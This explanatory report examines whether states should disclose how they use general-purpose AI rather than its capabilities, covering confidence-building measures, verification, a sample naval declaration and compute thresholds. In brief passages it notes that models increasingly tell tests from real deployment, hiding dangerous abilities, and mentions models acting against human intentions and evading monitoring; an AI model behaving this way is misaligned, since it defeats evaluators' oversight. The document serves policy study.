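# Disclosing how general-purpose AI is used, instead of what it can do, to reassure rival states

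## What it means to disclose the use of AI instead of its capability

Use-based transparency means disclosing who uses an AI model, for what purpose and under what controls. A government would use it to reassure a rival state by disclosing what its most advanced systems are for, but not how capable they are. Under capability transparency, a state instead discloses what a model can do, usually through test results, or how much computing power is behind it, without specifying the model's purpose.

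The choice between disclosing use and disclosing capability arises because the strongest AI models have no fixed purpose. An observer who finds a data centre full of AI chips in a satellite photograph cannot tell even roughly what it is for, as they could with a missile silo, and may assume the worst.

### One model, two jobs

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks without being rebuilt for each. Some writers use "foundation model" to mean much the same thing. The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model from the system around it. For example, ChatGPT is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and access to the web.

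The main activities involving a general-purpose AI model are training, fine-tuning and inference. In training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model with further data, such as a collection of X-ray images. It is far cheaper, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. Inference is running the model to get answers, which doesn't change its weights. Most of what a foreign government would want to know about how a model is used concerns inference.

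A hospital, for example, might use the model to review patient records. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a link between ChatGPT and Epic, a patient-record system. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT summarises the relevant notes and laboratory results and cites the supporting entries. Physicians tested this on 27 clinical tasks and rated 99.1% of the responses safe, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026).

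Fortune (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an intelligence analyst who asks an AI assistant for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The assistant searches a secure library of classified reports and passes what it finds to a commercial model, which writes the answer. The model only processes the classified information, which remains stored in the library.

Both jobs involve finding documents, condensing them and citing them. They can also use the same weights, since switching from one document library to another requires neither training nor fine-tuning. A test of summarising would give the model the same score for both jobs. A foreign government that obtained the score would learn that the model handles long records well, but not whose records it is used on.

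The pairing is an illustration, but actual practice is close to it. OpenAI also supplies its technology to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for classified networks. The company has not said which model version serves either customer. The department has affirmed that its own intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Defense Intelligence Agency already uses commercial AI tools from other suppliers to support its analysts, as its chief AI officer explained to War Room (2026), a US Army War College podcast.

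### Inputs, capability and use

A state could open its inputs to view, or its models' capability, or their use, and a rival would learn something different from each.

Inputs are what goes into a model, above all chips and computing power. A rival could learn from them how large a state's AI effort is, but not what it is for. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that training a frontier model uses so much electricity and water, and gives off so much heat, that satellites and sensors might detect it. But computing power that a state has set aside for climate models would serve military simulations just as well, so Hickey calls the monitoring of computing power a coarse tool. Inputs are also many steps away from any weapon, so a rival that knows them exactly still knows little about the threat.

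Capability is what a model can do once it exists. Test results give a rival more direct evidence about what it fears, and sometimes they hint at the model's purpose. A model that excels at spotting missile movements in satellite images was probably trained to do so. But this hint disappears as models become more general, because the skills that matter to a military planner (long-term planning, analysis, writing code) are the ones that businesses pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The report adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. States may also be unwilling to share such results. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker,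 Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, observes that states often avoid security agreements that demand much openness about national capabilities.

Use covers who uses the AI, for what purposes and under what controls. Controls are easy to confuse with capability. Shoker and colleagues give the example of a model that can produce information about nuclear physics, which is a capability, but refuses to give details of bomb-building, which is a safeguard. The safeguard restricts what a user gets, though the knowledge may still be in the model. Other controls are outside the model, such as rules on who may log in or a requirement that the developer's staff oversee the work.

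Disclosures of this kind already exist, although nobody designed them for foreign governments. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is among the fullest. It identifies the user and permits "all lawful purposes" with three exceptions. The models may not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans, to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or to make high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval. It also describes the controls: the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety filters, and company engineers with security clearances work alongside the government.

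A reader in Beijing would learn a lot about the contract from this, but little about the danger to China. The surveillance clause protects "U.S. persons". For intelligence work, the contract refers to rules that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, which limits American agencies but doesn't reassure their targets. A disclosure can be detailed and, as far as anyone knows, true, but still address other people's concerns instead of a rival state's.

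A declaration of use can also be too vague to reassure anyone. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put advanced AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", with data synthesis and support for decisions among the stated aims. The department did not specify how it would use the tools, the Miami Herald reported, and the possibilities ranged from searching data for intelligence to drawing up lists of targets. "Lawful operational use" is closer to a permission than to a specific use such as "summarising logistics reports for the navy". Foreign readers study such statements, and they will first notice how specific the stated purposes are. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, examined the department's announcement within six weeks, including the grades of classified network and the phrase about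 lawful use.

### Confidence-building and arms control

When one government offers another this sort of information, diplomats call it a confidence-building measure, meaning a step, usually voluntary, that aims to reduce suspicion between states. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord in which 35 states agreed to notify one another of major military activities and to exchange information and observers, all voluntarily. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, agreed in 1963, was such a measure before the term existed.

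*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, from arms control, which reduces it through agreed limits and reductions. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors verified compliance by counting missiles, examining serial numbers and watching the missiles being destroyed. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the 2026 US-China talks on AI as confidence-building because they restrain neither side and include no means of verification or enforcement.

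The two categories partly overlap. The Stockholm Document of 1986 provided for confidence-building measures that states could verify, and the Vienna Document of 1990 combined on-site inspections with a yearly exchange of military information. A declaration of AI use could likewise begin as a voluntary statement and acquire checks later. Shoker and colleagues see it as an advantage that such measures can start small and are easy to change or drop. A nervous rival, however, has reason to discount measures that are easy to change or drop.

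Measures on use also have a precedent. In 2013 a UN group of experts on outer space distinguished measures that deal with capabilities from measures that deal with behaviours, and disclosing how AI is used is a measure of the second kind. Such disclosure is still mostly an idea. The 2023 workshop's list of measures for foundation models includes crisis hotlines, incident sharing, watermarks and joint exercises, but not declarations by states of who uses their AI and for what purposes. The nearest item is the system card, in which a developer describes a model and its risks.

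### Checking a declaration, and how long it stays true

A declaration here is a formal statement of which models a state runs, where, for whom and for what purpose. For example, a state might declare that a certain data centre runs a model that summarises records for its hospitals. The state that makes the declaration and must show that it is keeping to it is called the prover, and the state that checks is called the verifier.

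*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks for a verifier. The first is to confirm that the declared activity is what the prover says it is. The second is to confirm that nothing undeclared is going on, whether in the spare hours of a known data centre or in a hidden one. For the first task, engineers hope to use workload attestation, which is technical evidence that a computing job run on AI chips, such as a training run or a batch of customer requests, was the job declared. Such evidence might one day prove that a given model summarised text all night on given chips, but it would not by itself prove that the text came from hospitals.

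The difficulty of checking depends on two properties of the technology, which Hickey takes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use. It tends to be low for general-purpose models because, as Hickey writes, whether a system is civilian or military "depends on who the user is". Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is built into both civilian and military activity. High integration makes inspection dangerous for the prover, because an inspector may see much more than the AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites for this reason. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also expose a state's weaknesses.

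Some uses of AI might never be disclosed to the verifier. Laws that require companies to disclose how they use AI may exempt military, defence or intelligence uses on national-security grounds. Disclosures may also omit internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models within the company, including models it has never released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internal use as an area where outsiders know especially little. A state could publish a complete account of how its hospitals use AI without disclosing either the exempt uses or developers' internal use.

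Even a verified declaration describes only how the AI was being used on the day of the check. Repurposing latency is the time it takes to move a model, or the chips it runs on, from a declared use to an undeclared one. The longer this takes, the easier it is to tell the two uses apart. In the hospital example it could be very short, since the operator has only to connect another library. Elsewhere it could be long. Hickey notes that turning a civilian model into a military one may require further research, testing in military conditions, joining the model to weapons or other hardware, and making it compatible with existing defence systems.

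Breakout time is the interval between a state's decision to abandon the declared use and a result that matters militarily or strategically. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A state might switch its hospital chips to weapons design in an afternoon but need a year to produce a useful design. The latency would be an afternoon and the breakout time a year, so a rival that could detect the switch promptly would have most of the year to respond. If the state instead used the chips to find targets in intelligence it already held, it might get a useful result the same day.

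Two separate questions therefore recur throughout this subject: can anyone check a declared use, and does it reassure anyone if the state can change it overnight? Even perfect verification gives only an hour of certainty if the use can change in an hour, and a use that takes years to change offers little comfort if nobody can confirm it.

Views on disclosure fall into roughly three camps. Some people favour disclosing how a state uses AI, arguing that rivals fear its purposes and that it can describe its users and controls without revealing how capable its models are. Others favour disclosing capability and computing power, which they consider easier to measure and slower to change than a stated purpose. Sceptics expect neither to reassure rivals, because AI is so adaptable and widespread that rivals would still have to guess at a state's intentions, and the inspections that might settle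 the question would reveal too much.

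## The case for disclosing use

It is hard to infer a state's intentions from its technology. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) ask how states can interpret each other's actions when "possession of the technology cannot predict how a party intends to use it". If its rivals are guessing how it uses AI, a government that wants to reassure them should tell them.

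Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *The GPT Dilemma*, gives the most careful version of the reasoning for disclosing use. He works out where an outsider could tell civilian AI from military AI, and he finds the clearest signs in the hardware a model controls and the setting in which people deploy it. He does not propose that states declare their uses of AI one by one.

### Four stages from inputs to deployment

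Foundation models will both make economies more productive and strengthen armed forces. States therefore have good reason to adopt them widely, but each adoption gives rivals cause for worry. Hickey treats this dilemma as a lack of information about intentions. He judges how easily civilian and military activity can be told apart at each of four stages, which often overlap in practice: inputs, capabilities, system use cases and deployment.

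The inputs are data, algorithms and computing power. Data rates low because huge training datasets look much the same whoever gathers them. Fine-tuning data is more revealing because developers choose it for a particular task. Algorithms rate very low because developers keep the details secret, and a finished model's weights fit into fairly small files that someone could move unnoticed. Computing power rates highest, at low to medium. Weapons in the field need durable, secure chips more than fast ones, so a large stock of the fastest chips is weak evidence of civilian work. Chip stocks don't help identify military research or intelligence processing, which can use ordinary commercial chips.

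According to Hickey, civilian and military models become harder to tell apart as they grow more general, as they learn more about sensitive fields, and as outsiders become less certain what they can do. A missile has a known range, but nobody knows until they test it whether a model that helps doctors with diagnoses can also sort the wounded on a battlefield. Developers often test civilian models openly, while armed forces usually test theirs in secret, so a rival mostly sees the results that worry it least.

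At the third stage, the model is part of a system with software, hardware and a task. Software rates medium, while hardware gets the scheme's only high rating because weapons are specialised and outsiders can watch how a state tests and positions them. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American naval defence system that could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly at most other tasks. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy it in the Black Sea, since it would do little against Russian missiles and the United States was worried about Iran. He could believe the stated purpose because the equipment was poorly suited to others. A general model might learn to track longer-range missiles too, but Aegis would probably need new hardware to act on what the model had learned, and a rival is more likely to notice new hardware than new software.

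Hickey also considers how models change what states know about each other. Models make convincing fakes easier to produce, but they help analysts find patterns in satellite and sensor data. He leaves open which effect will be larger.

Deployment depends partly on specialisation. A drone has to navigate with a small onboard computer, whereas an office assistant needs broad analytical skill and runs in the cloud, so their models are easy to tell apart. Military planning and weapons research are much closer to their civilian counterparts. Deployment also depends on how far civilian progress spills over into military progress. Hickey expresses this as a ratio, y/x, where an improvement of x per cent at civilian work brings an improvement of y per cent at military work. A ratio near 1 means that almost every commercial advance is also a military one. He judged the ratio low in 2024, when models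 were too unreliable for many military settings. It has probably risen since, given that the War Department has brought commercial models onto classified networks.

Hickey therefore finds limits on weapons platforms more workable than limits on models. Developers are making models more general, and a state that agreed to limit generality would lose the economic benefits along with the military ones. A rule about which weapons may carry a model would avoid the economic loss. It would also apply to objects that inspectors can see, like the missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. For deployment, he recommends clearer protocols and red lines for military competition. He adds that states could trade an advantage where activity is hard to see for a concession where it is easier to see.

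Hickey's ratings are his own judgements and are not based on measurements. He concedes that an inspector who can count launchers would still struggle to confirm which model is inside one, because software is so easy to change. He also keeps a role for disclosing capability, since his "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" would let states test each other's models. His scheme implies that declarations of use are hard to check where rivals most need them. A rival can compare a declaration with what its satellites see when hardware makes the use visible, but it has little to compare it with when the software runs in a data centre.

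### Why describe the use instead of the model

Aegis also shows that the harm a system causes depends heavily on how people use it. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. According to the 2023 workshop proceedings, the system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected this, but the crew acted on the first reading. The commander of a nearby ship had worked out that the plane was civilian, but trusted Aegis to be more accurate and did not pass this on. Iran would have learned more about this danger from an account of who could order a launch, and on what evidence, than from the radar's specifications. The proceedings similarly argue that export controls on chips narrow a state's choices but do nothing about how it uses the technology it already has.

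Test results also go out of date quickly. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and Shoker and colleagues point out that human testers never have time to explore all of its capabilities. Cheap fine-tuning can then change the capabilities they did find. Published system cards often describe a base model, while customers receive a version that the developer has since adjusted. Last year's scores may therefore accurately describe a model that is no longer in use. A purpose such as reviewing patients' records could stay the same through several versions, although it could also change overnight.

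Some evaluation results would alarm a rival more than silence would. Hickey imagines an evaluation showing that a model can detect the movements of a mobile nuclear launcher. States move these launchers so that they can survive an attack and retaliate. A rival that saw this result would learn that its deterrent was in danger, and the state that published it would lose a military secret. Participants in the 2023 workshop similarly worried that machine learning could make the sea too transparent for nuclear forces to hide there.

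A high score might also push a rival to race, though the evidence is thin. Political leaders do treat AI as a contest. President Trump resisted calls to slow its development, arguing that this would help China catch up, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. But that doesn't show that publishing a score speeds anyone up. Anyone can test a publicly available model, as Hickey notes, so sharing those results gives little away. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for unreleased and military models. Shoker and colleagues favour exchanging test results, because a test reveals what a model does without revealing how its developer built it. The people who argue most clearly that possession does not predict use would still also disclose capability.

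Officials also have long experience writing rules about purpose. Some export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and others restrict how it may be used. The US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a rule about control rather than the software's ability. But governments have also regulated inputs. A 2023 White House order, since revoked, set reporting rules for models trained above a threshold of computing power, with a lower threshold for those trained mainly on biological data. Experience with rules about purpose is therefore only a modest argument for disclosing use.

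These arguments come from a small group of people. Shoker and Hickey both worked on OpenAI's geopolitics team, which co-hosted the 2023 workshop. An AI company has a commercial interest in rules that restrict weapons and users instead of models. The arguments may still be right, but they would be more persuasive if people without that interest supported them.

### Use and capability in two lists of measures

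The table sorts two lists of possible confidence-building measures by what a rival would learn, although several measures could go in more than one row. Participants in the 2023 workshop drew up one list, for foundation models. Puscas drew up the other in 2024 for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, so that states could test what they would be comfortable with.

| What a rival would learn about | The 2023 workshop | The 2024 UNIDIR list |
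|---|---|---|
| Use and controls | Marking of AI-made content; policies and procedures for approving systems | National AI strategies; legal reviews of weapons; military talks on doctrine; agreements to keep AI out of particular contexts; a code of conduct for autonomous weapons |
| Capability | Joint red-teaming | Best practices for testing |
| Both | System cards; incident sharing; sharing of datasets and evaluations | None |
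| Neither directly | Hotlines; table-top exercises | Common safety standards; civilian safety research; steps against proliferation and misuse; a UN group of experts |

Half of Puscas's ten entries concern use or controls. Only one concerns capability, and it covers testing methods, not scores. The workshop, which included people from AI laboratories, focused more on the models themselves. Several of its measures combine information about use and capability. A system card gives a model's intended uses along with the results of red-teaming, in which testers imitate malicious users to expose dangerous abilities. An incident report might concern a newly discovered ability or a campaign of misuse.

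However, most of the entries on use are promises or conversations, and would not describe to a rival what a state is doing. For example, states might agree not to use AI in certain high-risk areas. For legal reviews, Puscas suggests that a state publish the steps it follows and the departments involved, but withhold anything sensitive. The military talks come closest to disclosure. Officers would meet perhaps once a year to explain their doctrine and rules of engagement, go through scenarios that could escalate, and discuss non-weapons uses of AI.

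The workshop proceedings contain a more cautious option in a passage on policies and procedures, which the headline list omits. A state could publish how it buys and approves AI systems. If that reveals too much, it could name only the people who must approve a worrying capability, or just define which capabilities need extra approval. A rival would then know who is answerable without learning how good the systems are.

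Knowing how a system is used matters when something goes wrong. A 2021 UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon used in combat. Specialists disputed the description, and the proceedings cite the episode to show how hard it is for outsiders to understand what people and machines do together. Knowing what the drone could do would not have shown how much its operators had left it to do on its own.

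### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun to discuss exchanging information on military AI but have not agreed what to exchange. In June 2026 the UN held its first meeting on AI in the military domain, three days of informal talks in Geneva that the General Assembly had proposed the previous December. The options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary information exchanges, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Participants reached no consensus, Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the talks as a possible start to a permanent forum, and the great powers' reluctance to write rules together as an obstacle.

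Differences in terminology are also a problem. The agenda from UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office that organised the talks, included the question of how they hinder confidence-building. If a state declares that a human approves every strike, a rival needs to know what the state means by approval. European states had the same problem with cyber security in 2013, and Puscas notes that they agreed to share lists of their national terms voluntarily.

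Several non-Western governments already discuss AI in terms of purpose and control, but they want more than transparency. NDTV reported that India's ambassador at the Geneva talks, Charanjeet Singh, argued that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines" and called for developing countries to have fair access to AI. In earlier talks on autonomous weapons, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states, insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace a binding treaty, and Pakistan took the same position in 2023. These states might therefore resist a system of declarations if the major powers offered it instead of a treaty.

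China's preferred phrase is "peaceful use". At the UN in October 2026, it called for more international cooperation on the peaceful use of technology (China Daily, *China urges stronger arms control cooperation*, 2026). The phrase is about purpose, so it would suit a declaration of use, but a state can endorse it without naming any system.

The United States and China have gone further with each other, but on incidents. Before the two presidents met in September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, and Sedensky reported that he spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency". The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety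 channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel is used when something has gone wrong, whereas a declaration would cover normal operation. The two would work better together, because a rival that knows how a system normally runs can more easily judge whether an incident was an accident.

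UNIDIR has continued with the less contentious work. Its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security and Defence* (2026) addresses the first entry on Puscas's list, and *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) examines earlier cyber security talks for lessons on confidence-building. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute has also opened a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all five major nuclear powers, and is writing voluntary guidelines for companies.

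Buyers of military AI may collect much of the information that a declaration needs. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* recommends that states check suppliers carefully, make sure they can audit a system, plan how to communicate incidents, and analyse red lines. It also lists five questions to ask before signing a contract. A state that had done all this would already have most of the information for a declaration, and would only have to decide which parts to share with a rival.

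### A sample declaration

The declaration below is an illustration that uses an invented state, company and model. It covers one commercial model that helps a navy manage its supplies.

| Line | Illustrative entry | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model A, version 4, from Company B, fine-tuned on ship maintenance records | Which model to study, and whether the state has adapted it |
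| Operator | Company B, in its own cloud, with staff who can suspend the service | Who could change or stop the system, and whom to ask about a fault |
| Class of user | About 400 naval supply officers; no intelligence or operations staff | Which part of the state relies on the model, and on what scale |
| Purpose | Summarising stock and repair reports; forecasting demand for spare parts | What normal activity looks like, so that other activity stands out |
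| Connected systems | The supply database; no sensors, weapons or command networks | What the model could directly affect if it failed or someone misused it |
| Human approval | A supply officer signs each order; the head of naval logistics approves any new function | Whether a person stands between an output and an action, and who is answerable |
| Prohibited uses | Choosing targets, planning attacks, cyber operations, any part in nuclear decisions | Where the state draws its red lines, and what would count as a breach |
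| Notice of change | 30 days before any new class of user, purpose or connection | How long the other lines should stay true |

The declaration gives no test scores or chip counts, but it still reveals something about capability because it names Model A. The rival can test the model if it is on public sale, and if it is unreleased, the rival learns that it exists. The state could protect this information by leaving out the name, but the rival would then find it harder to connect the declaration with anything it could check.

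By Hickey's ratings, the line on connected systems should be the most useful, because outsiders can observe weapons and sensors better than any other part of a system. The line on purpose is more ambiguous, because a navy would forecast demand for spare parts both as routine peacetime work and before going to war.

The notice period runs from changes in use, so the state would not have to file a new declaration each time Company B improved its model. Somebody would still have to decide how large a change needs notice. The Vienna Document could tie its duties to numbers, such as exercises with more than 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, but there is no obvious equivalent for a new database connection. Without clear triggers, a state might report that nothing has changed. Puscas warns that this can happen with the forms states file under the Biological Weapons Convention, even when their biotechnology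 industries have advanced a great deal.

A state could also lie anywhere in its declaration. Shoker and colleagues observe that lying is easier when a technology provides little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules that others could use to name and shame the offender. A declaration would supply some of those rules, since a navy that connected Model A to its targeting network would be breaking its own published statement. Even a voluntary statement has some force. UNIDIR's specialists told Puscas that states have reacted sternly when others abruptly abandoned long-standing voluntary practices, such as reporting on their nuclear activities.

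## The case for disclosing capability and computing power

Stern reactions come only after a rival has broken its declaration, so a state that relies on the declaration also needs a defence, which can take years to build. Military planners therefore have good reason to prepare for what an opponent could do, whatever it declares. Even if the navy in the sample declaration is honest about its 400 supply officers, its rival might not change its plans, because the navy could be using Model A to choose targets next month. The rival would rather know how good the model is at that task and how many chips the navy could run it on.

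Use can also change faster than capability. An operator can give a model a new set of users in an afternoon, whereas training a better model takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning weakens this argument because it can add a particular skill quickly and with little computing power, but a large general improvement still takes a lot of work on many chips.

Chips are easier to count and control than data or algorithms because they are physical, and nobody can train or run AI without computing hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues make both points in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford. Hickey notes that in 2024 only one company, ASML, could make the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It had few customers, and export controls covered its sales, so inspectors and satellites might track both the machines and large stocks of chips. Spending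 is also evidence of computing power. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the AI company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. There is no comparable evidence of what an AI is used for. A count of specialised AI chips would still miss some computing power, because the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable.

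### Why deployment is harder to govern than development

Harack and colleagues judge that states would generally find it harder to govern how people use models than how developers build them. They give four reasons:

- People use models in many ways, in many places and on many kinds of equipment. The same answer can be acceptable in one context and a violation in another. A request to find flaws in a computer network might come from the network's defenders or from someone attacking it, and the text could be identical.
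- Checking use exposes more private and security-sensitive information than checking development. A training run mostly contains a developer's secrets, but a record of use also contains those of its customers, which may include armed forces.
- A small amount of use could be enough to do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon. A verifier would therefore have to examine a large share of all use, where a sample might otherwise do.
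- Most existing methods for proving that a model really produced a given answer take many times longer than producing the answer did.

The first two reasons apply directly to declarations of use. The third depends on what the rival fears. If it fears a single dangerous query, a declaration about AI use by 400 supply officers will do little to reassure it, but if it fears that a whole fleet depends on AI for targeting, occasional misuse matters less. The fourth is a technical limit that engineers may overcome.

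The same report rates how well states could verify six example agreements, both now and after five years of serious effort.

| Example agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
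| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These ratings support the case for capability less than the four reasons do. The row on data centres covers both training models and running them, so Harack and colleagues expect that states could eventually verify rules about either. The row on weapons looks at odds with Hickey's finding that weapons hardware is the easiest thing to tell apart because Hickey was asking whether an outsider can recognise a weapon, which may be possible by satellite. Harack and colleagues were asking whether one can check how the AI inside the weapon behaves, and a satellite can't do that.

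The ratings are judgements that rest on some pessimistic assumptions. For example, the report assumes that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given number of chips can achieve. Both would make simple chip counts less useful. A "yes" after five years also depends on governments choosing to install checking equipment in data centres and build a neutral data centre that both sides guard. There is no publicly known robust solution to the security problems of such a facility.

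### Sharing information before, during and after training

A verifier could look at a model at three points, and would learn more at each.

Before training, a verifier can examine only the developer's plan. A complete plan contains the data, the algorithms and the settings, including the model's starting weights. A verifier could use it to check whether the developer intends to use forbidden data, such as material on biological weapons, or more computing power than an agreement allows. But anyone who has the full plan can more or less reproduce the model, so no state would simply hand it over. Harack and colleagues suggest that automated tests could examine the plan inside the neutral data centre, where neither side would see the other's data. In a version they call greenlighting, the training chips stay locked until the plan passes. They also think partial plans, with the data but not the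 algorithms, deserve more study, because states might be willing to share something less sensitive.

The verifier could also test unfinished versions of the model during training. Only checks at this stage could stop a dangerous ability as it emerges. The tests would run many times, so they would have to be inexpensive, fast and automatic. If they ran on the developer's own machines, the developer might learn what the tests contain and prepare for them. Sending the unfinished model elsewhere would protect the tests but slow the training.

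Checks after training allow time to test the finished model thoroughly, but a state could complete a forbidden model before anyone caught it. Some states would still prefer to wait, since a delay helps them protect their secrets, and late checks could be a first step towards earlier ones.

States could also arrange their chips in fixed groups that make very large models slower and more expensive to train. This option is much cruder, but it reveals almost nothing, because inspectors could check the arrangement without knowing what the chips were doing. It would also hamper harmless large projects, and the groups might be hard to rearrange if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous.

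Hickey's "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" mostly concerns finished models. Its namesake, the Open Skies Treaty, let member states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory to gather information on military forces. Under Hickey's version, states would inspect one another's models through structured evaluations and red-teaming. Allies would probably go first. The United States and China would have to begin with less sensitive subjects and build trust before moving on to military ones.

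Hickey writes that the tests vary in quality and that a tester often can't tell whether the questions were in the model's training data, so a model may score well only because it has seen the answers. Tests also cover only dangers that someone has already thought of, so he would add red-teaming. Harack and colleagues advise states to write their own tests and keep parts of them secret, which would keep questions from leaking. Under either remedy, the inspected state could still choose which model to present.

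### What measurement offers in December 2026

Capability used to be hard to sum up in a number, but AI companies have recently begun to publish one, called pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better, and researchers also express it as "perplexity". It describes a model after its first stage of training, when it learns from a huge amount of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), pretraining loss has remained informative while many standard tests have become obsolete.

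In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, calculated from his data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A rival state watching chip deliveries could easily have missed this acceleration.

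Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives the details.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also get round a limit with almost no downside, by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. And a limit on the first stage of training could push them to do more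 reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. He would therefore also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Overall scores of this kind combine many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to put tests of different difficulty on one scale, which lets analysts compare models over a longer period and detect a sudden acceleration. That is closer to what a rival needs than a single exam result, which stops being informative once every new model passes.

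Computing power, meanwhile, has become a weaker guide. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) made the original case for using it in regulation, on the grounds that the computing power used to train a model is a good indicator of its capabilities and risks. The White House order of 2023 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10^25. But on the day of Kaplan's post, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that capable models could fall below the higher threshold. Anthropic has recommended the 10^25 threshold since June.

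A foreign government that watched only for models trained with at least 10^26 operations would have missed some of the strongest models in the world. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help until algorithms improved again. The total number of chips is still worth knowing, because it limits how many experiments and copies of a model a state can run.

### What a test result can miss

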